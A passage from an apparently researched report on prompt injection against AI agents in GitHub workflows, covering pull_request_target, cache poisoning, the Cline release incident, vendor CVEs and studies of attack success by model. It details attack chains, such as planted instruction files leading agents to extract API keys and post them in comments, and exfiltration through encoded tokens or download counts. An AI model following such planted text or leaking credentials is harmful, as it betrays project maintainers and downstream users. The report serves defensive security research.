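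The pull_request_target event is for jobs that need more access. It takes the workflow file from the default branch, and the checkout step also fetches the project's own files unless the workflow is configured to fetch others. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes this as safe by default, because the run executes no code from the fork.

That reasoning holds for scripts but not for agents, because the pull request's title and description are in the event record and can enter an agent's prompt without any of the fork's code running. GitHub describes the event as useful for labelling and triage, jobs that projects now give to agents.

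Configuration-file injection needs one more step under this event. The contributor's instruction file is not on the default branch, so the workflow has to fetch the contributor's files explicitly. Maintainers may reasonably do this if they want the agent to read the proposed code in place. In its guide, GitHub tells them to make sure the run only inspects this code as data and never executes it. An agent that loads AGENTS.md can comply with the letter of that rule, since it executes nothing in the file, and still follow the file's instructions.

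GitHub has tightened pull_request_target several times. Until December 2025, an outsider could open a pull request against an old branch and trigger the old version of a workflow that the maintainers had already fixed on the default branch. GitHub announced in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) that the event would always use the default branch from then on.

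In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its checkout action, which blocks fetching a fork's pull request code under pull_request_target. It also blocks this in workflow_run runs, which start after another workflow has run, if a pull request triggered the first workflow. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports that updated older versions do the same. A script can still download the code by other means, the protection does not cover runs started by a comment, and maintainers can turn it off.

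A broader restriction is due on 2 December 2026, a month later than GitHub first planned. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) says that public repositories will no longer run workflows on the pull_request_target event unless a policy explicitly allows it. The restriction will not apply to private or internal repositories, or to the issues and issue_comment events, which start many triage agents.

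Even when a workflow gives an agent both third-party text and a dangerous tool, the rules for the event that triggers it can determine whether an outsider can attack. Isbarov and colleagues tested a workflow in which Claude reads the log of a failed build and repairs the code. They added a test whose failure message contained instructions. When the pull request came from the repository owner's account, Claude moved a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs. When it came from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because its start condition checks a list of associated pull requests that GitHub leaves empty for forks.

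### Credentials left on the runner

The checkout step needs the workflow token to download the project. By default, it also saves the token on the runner for later steps. Isbarov and colleagues found it in the local Git configuration, encoded in base64, which anyone can reverse. They found this route only after three simpler attempts had failed. A sandbox removed the token from the environment of the agent's commands, and network rules blocked connections to outside servers, but the copy on disk remained, and Codex's sandbox allowed the agent to read it.

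A stolen workflow token expires when its job ends, but an API key for a model provider usually remains valid until someone revokes it.

The next table shows the settings of the five GitHub workflows that Isbarov and colleagues tested. All five came from the providers' published examples, and the researchers changed only the event that starts the Gemini workflow. Cline is an open-source coding agent.

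| Workflow | Starting event | Does checkout leave the token on disk? | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, pull request review | pull_request | Yes | View and comment on pull requests |
| Claude, issue triage | issues | Yes | Unrestricted |
| Codex, pull request review | pull_request | Yes | Whatever Codex's default sandbox allows |
| Gemini, assistant | pull_request_target (originally pull_request) | No | Shell, for five commands that read or print text |
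| Cline, assistant | issue_comment | Yes | Unrestricted |

Copying a provider's example may therefore be enough to create an agent that reads third-party text, holds write tools, and can reach a credential. Anthropic's triage example also lets any user start the workflow.

### Caches shared with release workflows

A cache stores files, typically downloaded packages, so that later runs do not have to fetch them again, and several workflows in a repository can share one. Before June 2026, GitHub let every run write to the cache, including runs that an outsider's comment had started. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes how an outsider who could influence a low-privilege run could plant files in the default branch's cache. A trusted workflow would later restore those files, and the attacker's code could then run with access to production secrets.

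Wang and colleagues cite Clinejection, a case in which prompt injection through an issue combined with cache poisoning to compromise a release workflow. Narrowing the workflow token would not have prevented this. The cache step uses the cache service's own credentials, according to trackr.live's *GitHub Logs the Workflow Run, Not the Cache Write*, so a triage agent with a read-only token could still have altered what the release workflow installed.

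The chain of agents in the authority formula therefore has to include ordinary workflows. If an agent can write a file that a more privileged run will trust, W(a) includes whatever that file can make the run do. GitHub now gives a run read-only access to the default branch's cache if someone other than a collaborator could have triggered the run. According to GitHub's current documentation, a workflow can opt out of this restriction, but doing so brings the risk back.

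### Comments as output and as an exit

A review agent uses the same tool, permission and connection to GitHub whether its comment explains a leap-year bug or contains an API key. Isbarov and colleagues found outside servers blocked but could still get the token out through the review itself. A firewall does not help here, because the agent must reach GitHub to post its review.

Attackers already use GitHub to extract stolen data without an AI agent. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes attackers who used stolen tokens to plant workflows in private repositories. The workflows printed secrets into their run logs, and the attackers downloaded the logs through GitHub's own interface, so security teams had no outside domain to block.

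GitHub normally masks secrets in logs, but only when they appear exactly as stored, so the attackers encoded them first. The hidden comment in the Gemini CLI issue also contained a request for an encoded token. A filter that searches an agent's comments for known passwords would likewise miss encoded ones.

An agent can also leak secrets through other write tools. In Daelman's test, the triage agent used its issue-editing tool to put test tokens in the body of an issue. In a public repository, anyone could have read them there, and removing the comment tool would not have stopped the leak.

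### One run from trigger to effect

Isbarov and colleagues ran the following attack in their own temporary repository. They used Google's example workflow for Gemini CLI but changed its trigger to pull_request_target, an option that Google documents with a security warning.

1. An outsider opens a pull request that adds a GEMINI.md file.
2. GitHub starts the project's workflow. The run receives the Gemini API key and a way to post comments.
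3. The checkout step places the contributor's files, including GEMINI.md, in the working directory.
4. Gemini CLI starts there and loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory. This is where the two sides join, because the process that holds the project's key now has an outsider's text among its instructions.
5. The agent follows the file and runs a shell command to look for the key. Gemini CLI removes the key from the environment of any command it starts, but the command can read it from the environment of Gemini CLI's own process.
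6. The agent includes the key in its review comment, where anyone can read it.

All three Gemini models did this in every run, but none did when the same instruction was in the pull request's description. An older pipeline could have gone through the first three steps without harm. For example, a script that only counted changed lines would also have had the outsider's file on disk and the project's key in memory, but it would not have treated the file as instructions.

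In a public repository, GitHub's planned restriction would stop this attack at step 2 unless a policy allowed the event. The newer checkout action would stop it at step 3 unless the maintainers had opted out or fetched the files another way. Neither protection applies when an outsider attacks a triage agent by opening an issue, because the issue starts the workflow through a different event and the workflow doesn't need to check out the outsider's files.

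## Documented cases in review and triage tools

Between May 2025 and August 2026, security researchers published attacks on agents that read GitHub issues and pull requests. Most were demonstrations, but in one case, at the coding-agent company Cline, an unknown person published an unauthorised release that users downloaded about 4,000 times. Part of the account of how they did it is still inference.

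### An assistant with access to private repositories

The earliest case, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), involves a developer's own assistant rather than an agent in a workflow. The assistant uses GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In the demonstration, which runs on Claude 4 Opus, a developer with both public and private repositories asks the assistant to deal with the open issues in a public one.

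heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* describes an issue in which the attacker asked for more information about the project's author in the readme file, claimed that the author did not care about privacy, and requested a list of the author's other repositories. The assistant had the developer's permission to read the private repositories and a tool for opening pull requests. It collected the information and put it in a pull request to the public repository, where anyone could read it even if the pull request was never merged.

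DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs call the problem architectural rather than a flaw in the server's code. They say developers can avoid it by checking each action before approving it, but suspect that many tell the assistant to stop asking for approval. If so, having a person present gives less protection than it seems to.

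In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted server would scan an agent's tool calls to public repositories and block any that contained credentials. Users can normally override the block. GitHub presents the scan as a defence against planted instructions that trick an agent into pasting credentials, and it should catch an ordinary API key. It would probably not have stopped Invariant Labs' proof of concept, which published personal details and the names of private repositories.

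### Google's triage agent for Gemini CLI

In a case from December 2025, Daelman tested the Gemini CLI triage workflow, whose agent ran without a developer present. The test issue began as a complaint about a login button and continued with text that looked like an addition to the project's GEMINI.md file. The agent, which held three credentials and could edit issues, followed the added text and published two of the credentials in the issue. GEMINI.md itself had not changed, so protecting it would not have prevented the attack.

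Google received the report through its reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities and fixed the workflow within four days. Daelman's company, Aikido, calls the case the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise a build pipeline. Daelman attacked only a private copy, so he demonstrated a serious weakness in a live project without harming it. He also reports the same weakness at five or more Fortune 500 companies, but this is hard to check because he is not naming them while repairs are under way. Aikido also sells a scanner for the problem.

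By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's components check who started them and run only for people with write access. Maintainers can turn this check off, and Cline's maintainers did so a few weeks after Daelman's report.

### Cline: from a triage bot to an unauthorised release

Cline's coding agent had reached 5 million installs by the company's count. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a bot that ran Claude on every new issue to give the person who filed it a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the bot by opening an issue.

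The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness within days. Khan's *Clinejection* describes a bot whose prompt included the issue title. The bot could run shell commands, write files and fetch web pages, and the job held Cline's Anthropic API key. But according to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the workflow token could only read the code and write to issues, which is close to the minimum for a triage bot.

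An attacker could use an issue title to get the bot to install a package containing the attacker's code. Khan tested this step in a copy of the repository with his own API key, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. The attacker could then poison the cache that the bot shared with Cline's nightly release workflow, and through it get the tokens used to publish Cline.

These tokens were for nightly test releases, but they could also publish production releases. The marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for both kinds of release. npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers install packages, ties a token to a package, and Cline's command-line program used the same package for both.

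| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage bot |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately; three later attempts to reach Cline also fail |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release runs fail in a way that suggests someone has tampered with the cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; within 30 minutes, Cline removes the vulnerable workflows and starts replacing credentials |
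| 10 February | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to hold working publishing credentials for Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing credential |
| 17 February | Someone publishes cline@2.3.0 on npm; Cline withdraws it about eight hours later |

Cline deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February, so the exposed one stayed active. According to Rizwan, npm's management page showed no active tokens when the maintainers checked. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine.

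#### What is known about the npm token

The evidence for the final step is strong. Cline says the publisher used a token that Cline had failed to revoke, and OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the security advisory for the release, attributes the release to a compromised npm token. StepSecurity found in npm's records that the publisher had released version 2.3.0 by hand from Cline's account, without the attestation that normally links a Cline release to its source code and build.

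The evidence that someone tampered with the cache is good but circumstantial. The failed runs left an unusual trace that Khan associates with Cacheract, a tool he wrote to demonstrate cache poisoning. The same trace appeared in the workflow that published to npm. The npm token was still active when the anonymous email arrived, which is also consistent with a theft before 9 February.

The link to the triage bot is an inference, though the bot is the most likely explanation. Khan calls it the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it, and he writes only that the person who published the release was "presumably" the one who exploited the weakness. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done through the bot but doesn't identify a malicious issue or a run in which it happened. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed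 how the token was stolen. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw, but the public evidence doesn't support that certainty.

#### Harm and repairs

The release was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* on the news aggregator Particle.news. Fewer people may have been affected, since automated builds also download packages. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs judged the overall impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Rizwan agrees, and adds that the editor extensions were unaffected. The harm was small mainly because whoever published the release chose to install OpenClaw. The same token would have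 let them publish a program that stole passwords.

Cline admitted to Khan that its response to his January report had been unacceptable. It removed its AI triage workflows and says any future automation will be read-only, with no shell. It also stopped using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials and now publishes to npm only through GitHub Actions, with no long-lived token to steal. Cline had adopted the more secure publishing method before the attack, but Plate (2026) points out that the attacker could bypass it with an old-style token.

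Cline's bot did not fully comply with least privilege. Its workflow token was narrow, but it also had a shell, which it did not need to sort issues. The maintainers had limited only one part of W(a), so an audit of the token alone would have found nothing wrong. Khan's first recommendation to Cline was to remove the shell and the tools for changing files. Rizwan concludes that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

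### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on agents from three vendors. Guan calls the method "Comment and Control", according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The name is a play on "command and control" servers, which criminals use to direct hacked computers. The attacker needs no such server because both the instructions and the stolen credentials travel through GitHub.

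Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes for security flaws, read the title of a pull request and could run commands on a runner that held an API key and a workflow token. Guan wrote a title that caused the tool to extract both, and they appeared in a public comment as if they were review findings, according to Techzine. Google's Gemini CLI Action read an issue and its comments, held the Gemini API key and could post comments. It published the full key in a comment. GitHub's Copilot agent had extra runtime protections, but these were not enough either.

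By default, GitHub does not give secrets to workflow runs from forks, which limits Guan's attack on the Claude reviewer, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. The attack on Gemini through a GitHub issue does not depend on a fork.

All three companies confirmed the findings, but they responded differently:

- Anthropic classed the problem as critical, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. It blocked one of the commands he had used. Guan says the attack should still work in principle with different wording, though he did not attempt a full bypass of the fix.
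- Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's instructions. The agent kept the same tools.
- GitHub at first called the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce, according to a press report that ThreatCluster copied. It later paid $500, told the researchers that their work had prompted useful internal discussions, and classed the problem as a known architectural limitation.

GitHub's answer is close to Guan's own diagnosis, though it may look dismissive. He says prompt injection is not a bug here, since "it is context that the agent is designed to process". If he is right, no small patch can remove the problem, and what matters is what the agent can reach. Guan criticises Anthropic for taking away one dangerous command instead of giving the reviewer only the tools it needs for a review. These attacks were demonstrations too, and the fault he identifies is excess privilege,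 which least privilege is supposed to prevent.

### Flaws in the software around the model

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents at the Black Hat conference. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, running their default configurations. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes Meged stealing secrets from those repositories. Two of the flaws have June entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so the August talk explained weaknesses that the vendors had already fixed.

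#### Anthropic: a web page request that leaked secrets

Meged went through three rounds with Anthropic in about three months, according to an attendee's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*. In the first, Claude read an issue and could run a few pre-approved Git commands. Anthropic ran 23 checks on the text of each command, but Meged found a legitimate Git option that started another program and triggered none of them. An attacker could then send every secret in the workflow out of the runner.

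Anthropic removed most of the shell access, but Claude Code could still run certain read-only commands without asking. One of them could read files outside the project's folder, including some that held secrets. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model, because it had never intended the folder restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in any way to get data out. Meged then found a way, through a feature that copied tool results into the run's summary, and Anthropic closed it.

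In the third round, CVE-2026-54316, Claude Code could fetch pages from certain well-known sites without asking permission, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model. Hugging Face counts requests for some of a model's files as downloads and displays the totals. Planted text could make Claude request files in a pattern that depended on a secret, so the attacker could work out the secret from the public download counts.

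OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates the flaw as medium, at 6.0 out of 10, and lists version 2.1.163 as the fix. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), these requests also bypassed the maintainers' own list of allowed tools, so a project could have limited that list to the tools its task needed and still been exposed. Fetching a page belongs in W(a) because the request changed a number that the attacker could see. The case makes the definition of a write tool harder to apply, since fetching appears to be reading.

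Microsoft (2026) found in June that Claude Code's GitHub Action could expose workflow secrets while processing untrusted content. Also in 2026, GMO Flatt Security found a way around the action's caller check in one of its modes, and used the triage workflow from Anthropic's Claude Code repository as an example of what an attacker could then reach.

#### Google: a settings file and an ignored tool list

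Google's advisory of 24 April 2026, available as OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), covers two flaws and credits Meged along with Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Gemini CLI. When no human was present, the tool automatically trusted whatever folder it ran in and loaded settings from it. An outsider's pull request could supply a settings file that ran commands on the runner before the agent's sandbox started. The attack begins with the same kind of pull request as a prompt injection, but it isn't one, because the outsider didn't have to persuade the model of anything. INCIBE lists a severity of 10.0 under the newest version of the scoring system and 7.8 under the previous one.

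The other flaw does involve prompt injection. Automated workflows often run Gemini CLI in a mode that approves every tool call, since nobody is there to approve them. In that mode, the program ignored the list of permitted shell commands, so a maintainer who had allowed one harmless command had in effect allowed all of them. Google recommends a strict list for workflows that triage outsiders' issues, so maintainers who followed its advice could still be vulnerable. According to the attendee's notes, Google's own triage workflow was vulnerable, and a single issue from any account could have exposed its secrets and given an attacker write access to the repository. If the workflow that Daelman examined ran in the same mode, its four permitted commands may have restricted the agent less than they appeared to.

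Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1, even though the change would break some existing workflows. The program now applies the list of commands in every mode and loads a folder's settings only after someone has declared the folder trusted. Google tells maintainers whose workflows process outsiders' text to follow its hardening guide before declaring the folder trusted. Maintainers now make a decision that the program used to make for them, and a careless maintainer can still trust the folder without reading the guide.

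#### OpenAI: two runs in one folder

OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues already split the work between two runs of Codex. The first read the issue and classified it, a fixed script checked the classification, and the second, which held a GitHub token, applied the label. But both runs worked in the same folder. An attacker's issue could make the first run write an AGENTS.md file there, which the second run would load as instructions. The classification itself was normal, so it passed the script's check. The attendee's notes describe the first run as having no tools, but it could evidently still write a file.

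OpenAI moved the runs into separate jobs with separate copies of the project, made the sandbox read-only and protected AGENTS.md from changes. None of the CVE entries that Meged discussed covers this case, but it is the most relevant one to separating roles, because the designers had tried to separate them and overlooked a second path between the two runs.

### What removing a tool or a secret would have changed

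In the table, "secret" includes access to private data. The last two columns show whether each change alone would have stopped the result described.

| Case | What the agent read | What it held | Result | Without the write tools | Without the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server, May 2025 | Issue in a public repository | Access to private repositories; pull requests | Demonstration: private details published | Stopped | Stopped |
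| Gemini CLI triage, December 2025 | Issue title and body | Three credentials; issue editing; shell | Demonstration: test credentials published | Stopped | Stopped, but a stranger could still edit issues |
| Cline, December 2025 to February 2026 | Issue title | Shell; access to a shared cache | Real harm, assessed as low: unauthorised release | Stopped, if the bot was the way in | Not stopped by removing the bot's own secrets |
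| Comment and Control, April 2026 | Pull request titles, issues, comments | Credentials; commands; commenting | Demonstration: credentials published | Stopped | Stopped, but a stranger could still misuse the tools |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-54316 | Text planted in the agent's input | Secrets on the runner; web fetching | Demonstration: secrets leaked through download counts | Stopped only if fetching counts as a write tool | Stopped |
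| Gemini CLI settings file, CVE-2026-12537 | No text needed; the program loaded a settings file | Whatever the runner held | Advisory: an outsider's code could run | Not stopped | Theft stopped, but the code would still run |
| Gemini CLI tool list, April 2026 advisory | Issue | Shell; credentials | Demonstration: route to secrets and write access | Stopped, if the whole shell went | Theft stopped, but a stranger could still run commands |
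| Codex duplicate finder, August 2026 | Issue, then a planted AGENTS.md | File writing in the first run; GitHub token in the second | Demonstration: outsider's instructions reached the run with the token | Stopped | Planted instructions still reached the second run, but without a token to use |

Removing the write tools would have stopped most of these attacks. The exceptions, in practice, are the two with CVE entries. The settings file ran its commands without any tool call. The Claude Code flaw used a tool for fetching documentation pages, which few maintainers would have considered a write tool, and removing it from the allowed list did not block access to the approved sites. Before the vendors knew about these flaws, a maintainer could have protected secrets from them only by keeping the secrets off the runner.

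Cline's publishing tokens, by contrast, were never in the triage job, but the bot's shell could affect a workflow that did hold them. Even if a maintainer had removed every secret from the triage job, that route to the release would have stayed open.

These cases are weaker evidence against least privilege than they first appear, because three of the projects had arguably not tried it. Cline's bot had a shell it did not need, Guan makes the same complaint about Anthropic's reviewer, and the assistant in the GitHub MCP case could read private repositories while it worked on a public one. The two flaws in tool lists are harder to explain this way, because the software would not have enforced even a suitably narrow list. However, a vendor can repair that fault in enforcement.

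None of the cases involves an agent like the calendar project's triage bot, which has no secrets, no shell and only the tools its task requires. That may be because such agents are harder to abuse, but it probably also reflects what researchers look for. Vendors pay for reports of credential theft and give them severity scores, whereas a researcher who got a bot to apply the wrong label would have little to report.

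## How common the exposure is and how often attacks succeed

The documented cases prove that attacks on combined agents can work, but they are a poor guide to how often they work, because researchers picked the targets and had little reason to publish failed attempts. Three studies from 2026 provide numbers. Wang and colleagues searched for workflows that a stranger could influence, Nakibly and Babo searched for attacks that people had posted on GitHub, and Isbarov and colleagues ran their own attacks in live workflows.

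### Workflows open to a stranger

Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, each using at least one AI action from their catalogue. Their detector uses static analysis, which means it reads workflow files without running them. It tracks outsiders' text through variables, steps and jobs, and reports a workflow if the text reaches an agent's prompt and either the agent or a later script can act on the result. It excludes workflows that only trusted people can start.

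The detector reported 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed each one by hand, rejected 23 as false alarms, and judged the other 496 "exploitable under our threat model". Those 496 are 3.7% of all the workflows in the study.

Nobody attacked these workflows, so "exploitable" means only that an outsider can start the run, the outsider's text reaches the prompt, and something afterwards can act on it. In the notation of the authority formula, the stranger's issue is in S(a) and W(a) is not empty. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model would follow a planted instruction. Their detector treats anything the model writes after reading the stranger's text as possibly influenced by the stranger. They also acknowledge that some paths may fail for reasons the workflow file doesn't show, such as a missing secret or a repository policy.

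The maintainers' responses are a partial check on these findings. Other people had already reported 153 of the 496 cases, and 343 were new. Wang and colleagues prioritized the 187 new cases in repositories with at least one star (GitHub's version of a bookmark) or one successful workflow run. The other 156 were in repositories with neither, many of which are probably abandoned experiments. Only 85 of the 187 had a private channel for reporting the problem. The researchers received 26 responses, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases.

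In 391 of the exploitable workflows, or 78.8%, a stranger could influence an operation that writes to GitHub or calls its API, such as labelling, commenting or editing. A stranger could influence a shell or another tool in 61.9% and a file in 16.3%; these groups overlap. Only four workflows had a path to an outside server. The typical exposure is therefore closer to the calendar project's triage bot than to Cline's. In 86.5% of cases the text comes from an issue, and GitHub's new restrictions on pull_request_target do not cover issues.

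The overall figure of 3.7% hides large differences between components. The shares below follow from Wang and colleagues' counts.

| Component | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| OpenAI's codex-action | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Anthropic's claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

GitHub's component only returns text, which a later script uses, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's components check by default who started them. Copying also explains part of the difference, since 93 of the 519 reports concerned copies of a single GitHub template that posts an AI-written summary under each new issue. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but this did not fix existing copies.

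The count is probably too low for other reasons too. It misses text that the agent fetches itself, instruction files in a pull request, and agents that a project starts from its own script instead of a catalogued action. It also leaves out workflows that only maintainers can start, even though a maintainer may well start one on a stranger's pull request. Wang and colleagues sampled 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised and found 13 real cases that their detector had missed.

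### Attacks that people have posted

Nakibly and Babo looked for attempted attacks instead. They collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million items, and added about 48 million issues, pull requests and comments from an archive going back to August 2025. Their detector picked out text inside HTML comments, and two language models narrowed the results to 13,141 items that seemed to address an AI agent. In 60% of these, the hidden text came entirely from the project's own templates, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. Reviewers then read each of the remaining 5,251 items.

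They found 43 attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items. They defined an attack as an attempt to make someone else's agent act against that party's interests. Without the manual review, the count would have been far too high, because the models had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks and only 32 of those labels were right.

Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted an agent that the project ran: 17 a triage agent, five a CI agent and two a review agent. The other 19 targeted any coding agent that read them. Eleven of those 19 came from one account, which posted the same bait in 11 of its own repositories and asked any agent that worked on the issue to star the account's other projects. Excluding that account, three quarters of the attacks (24 of 32) targeted a project's own agent.

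The most common goal was to obtain secrets, in 19 attacks. Another 16 tried to make the agent do an unrelated task, and eight tried to change its verdict. Nine attacks named the target's tools or output fields, so their writers had evidently read the workflow file.

Security researchers probably wrote some of the attacks. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack has run, and the median account was 2.8 years old. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets and the project cannot tell a successful probe from a theft. They did not check whether any of the 43 attacks worked against its actual target.

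### What a search for hidden text misses

An attacker only needs to hide an instruction if a person might read it before the agent acts. A triage agent often starts as soon as someone opens an issue, so hiding the instruction may not help much. Khan's demonstration against Cline used an issue title, and Guan's attack on Anthropic's reviewer used a pull request title. Both titles were visible, so this search would have missed both attacks.

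The search also excluded code, commit messages and agent instruction files, so it doesn't measure how often anyone has tried configuration-file injection. Its coverage of comments was limited because they came only from the archive, which by August 2026 held roughly 2% of the issues that Nakibly and Babo's own collection recorded for that month. For these reasons, Nakibly and Babo call their counts lower bounds.

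There is a little evidence about visible attacks. Before deciding to focus on hidden text, Nakibly and Babo searched one month of issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they excluded the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained. Of these, 116 were false alarms, often people discussing prompt injection or quoting an example. This suggests that crude, visible attacks are also rare. But a keyword search would miss attacks written as plausible stories in ordinary English, which OpenAI describes as increasingly common.

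### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested each of the 43 attacks on five models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. Each model played the role of the targeted agent and received the item's title and raw text. It could request four tools, including a shell and a way to post comments, but the tools were fakes that only recorded the request. The researchers also ran each item without its HTML comments. They counted an attack as successful only if the model took the planted action with the comment present and not without it.

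GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, carried out eight of the 43 attacks, or 19%. The other four carried out none. Seven of the eight attacks targeted triage agents, which is a problem for maintainers because a small, cheap model is a natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue.

The stronger models resisted some attacks by not answering. Opus 5.5 returned nothing for 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet 5.5 for 16, so a real agent would have left those issues unsorted. This does much less harm than a stolen token, since the attacker mostly stops work on their own issue.

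The replay shows that some of the posted attacks were usable, but not how often such attacks succeed in practice. Each model gave one response per item, so Nakibly and Babo judged multi-step attacks on the first step alone. They also wrote the agents' instructions, and a project's real instructions might make its agent safer or less safe. The attackers had written for whatever model the project was using at the time, and an attacker targeting Opus 5.5 would presumably write something different.

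### Live attacks by model and path

Isbarov and colleagues tested eleven attacks in five GitHub workflows, using their own temporary repositories. They ran each attack five times per model. For most attacks, they checked the result on GitHub itself, such as by looking for a token in a posted comment. When the goal was to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, a language model judged the review and the researchers checked every verdict.

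The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded out of the number tried on each model. The middle column covers attacks placed in the text of a pull request or issue, and the right-hand column covers attacks placed in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md.

| Model | Pull request or issue text | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
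| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Attacks in ordinary text succeeded in four of 30 combinations, two of them on GPT-4o mini, the oldest OpenAI model tested. Attacks in instruction files succeeded in 14 of 18, and seven of the nine models followed both files. How an instruction reached the model therefore mattered more than which company made the model.

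Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks, so a model can learn to distrust a planted instruction file. It is less clear that newer models will do so automatically, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed both files. Isbarov and colleagues decline to infer a trend from two attacks per model, and the table doesn't include later models such as Opus 5.5.

The wording of the attacks seems to have mattered little. The researchers had a language model rewrite two of the attacks in ten ways and tried each version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version worked when placed in CLAUDE.md and failed when placed in the pull request description. Like all the results for the Claude and Codex reviewers, these assume a run with more access than an ordinary fork gets.

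The table leaves out one attack, which succeeded in all four workflows where the researchers tried it. The attacker submits a pull request with a maximum-length description and gets the agent to write a long reply, which runs up the project's bill with the model provider. Opus 4.7, which had resisted every other attack, complied with this one. Each such pull request cost the researchers $1.11, and one that the model refused still cost $0.32. The amounts are small, but they show that an agent can do some harm without following an instruction that looks out of place.

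Platform details may also affect whether an attack succeeds. Claude never leaked a token in response to text in a pull request description on GitHub or GitLab, but the same attack worked in all five runs on Hugging Face. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that their Hugging Face agent did not separate the description from the operator's instructions, but they did not confirm this.

### What simulators got wrong

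Live tests are slow, so most research on prompt injection uses software that simulates the agent's tools. Isbarov and colleagues compared results from three of these simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with live results for the same 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In the live tests, the attack succeeded for 14 of the 69 combinations.

AgentDojo predicted only four of the 14 successful attacks and wrongly predicted that eight of the 55 failed attacks would succeed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that all 69 would fail. They missed every successful attack but still matched the live results 80% of the time, compared with 74% for AgentDojo, because most attacks failed.

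The errors came from the simulated environment. In one attack, the model followed the injected instructions and looked for the token that the checkout step leaves on disk. The simulated shell had no such file and returned nothing, so the simulator recorded a failure. A simulator also made the opposite error, letting an agent send data to an outside server when the real runner would have blocked it. None of the three simulators was built for this setting, as Isbarov and colleagues point out, and one that modelled the runner would do better.

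Nakibly and Babo's replay partly avoids this problem because it counted the model's request regardless of what the fake tool returned. But it doesn't show whether a real runner would have stopped the request.

### A public competition and the developers' own figures

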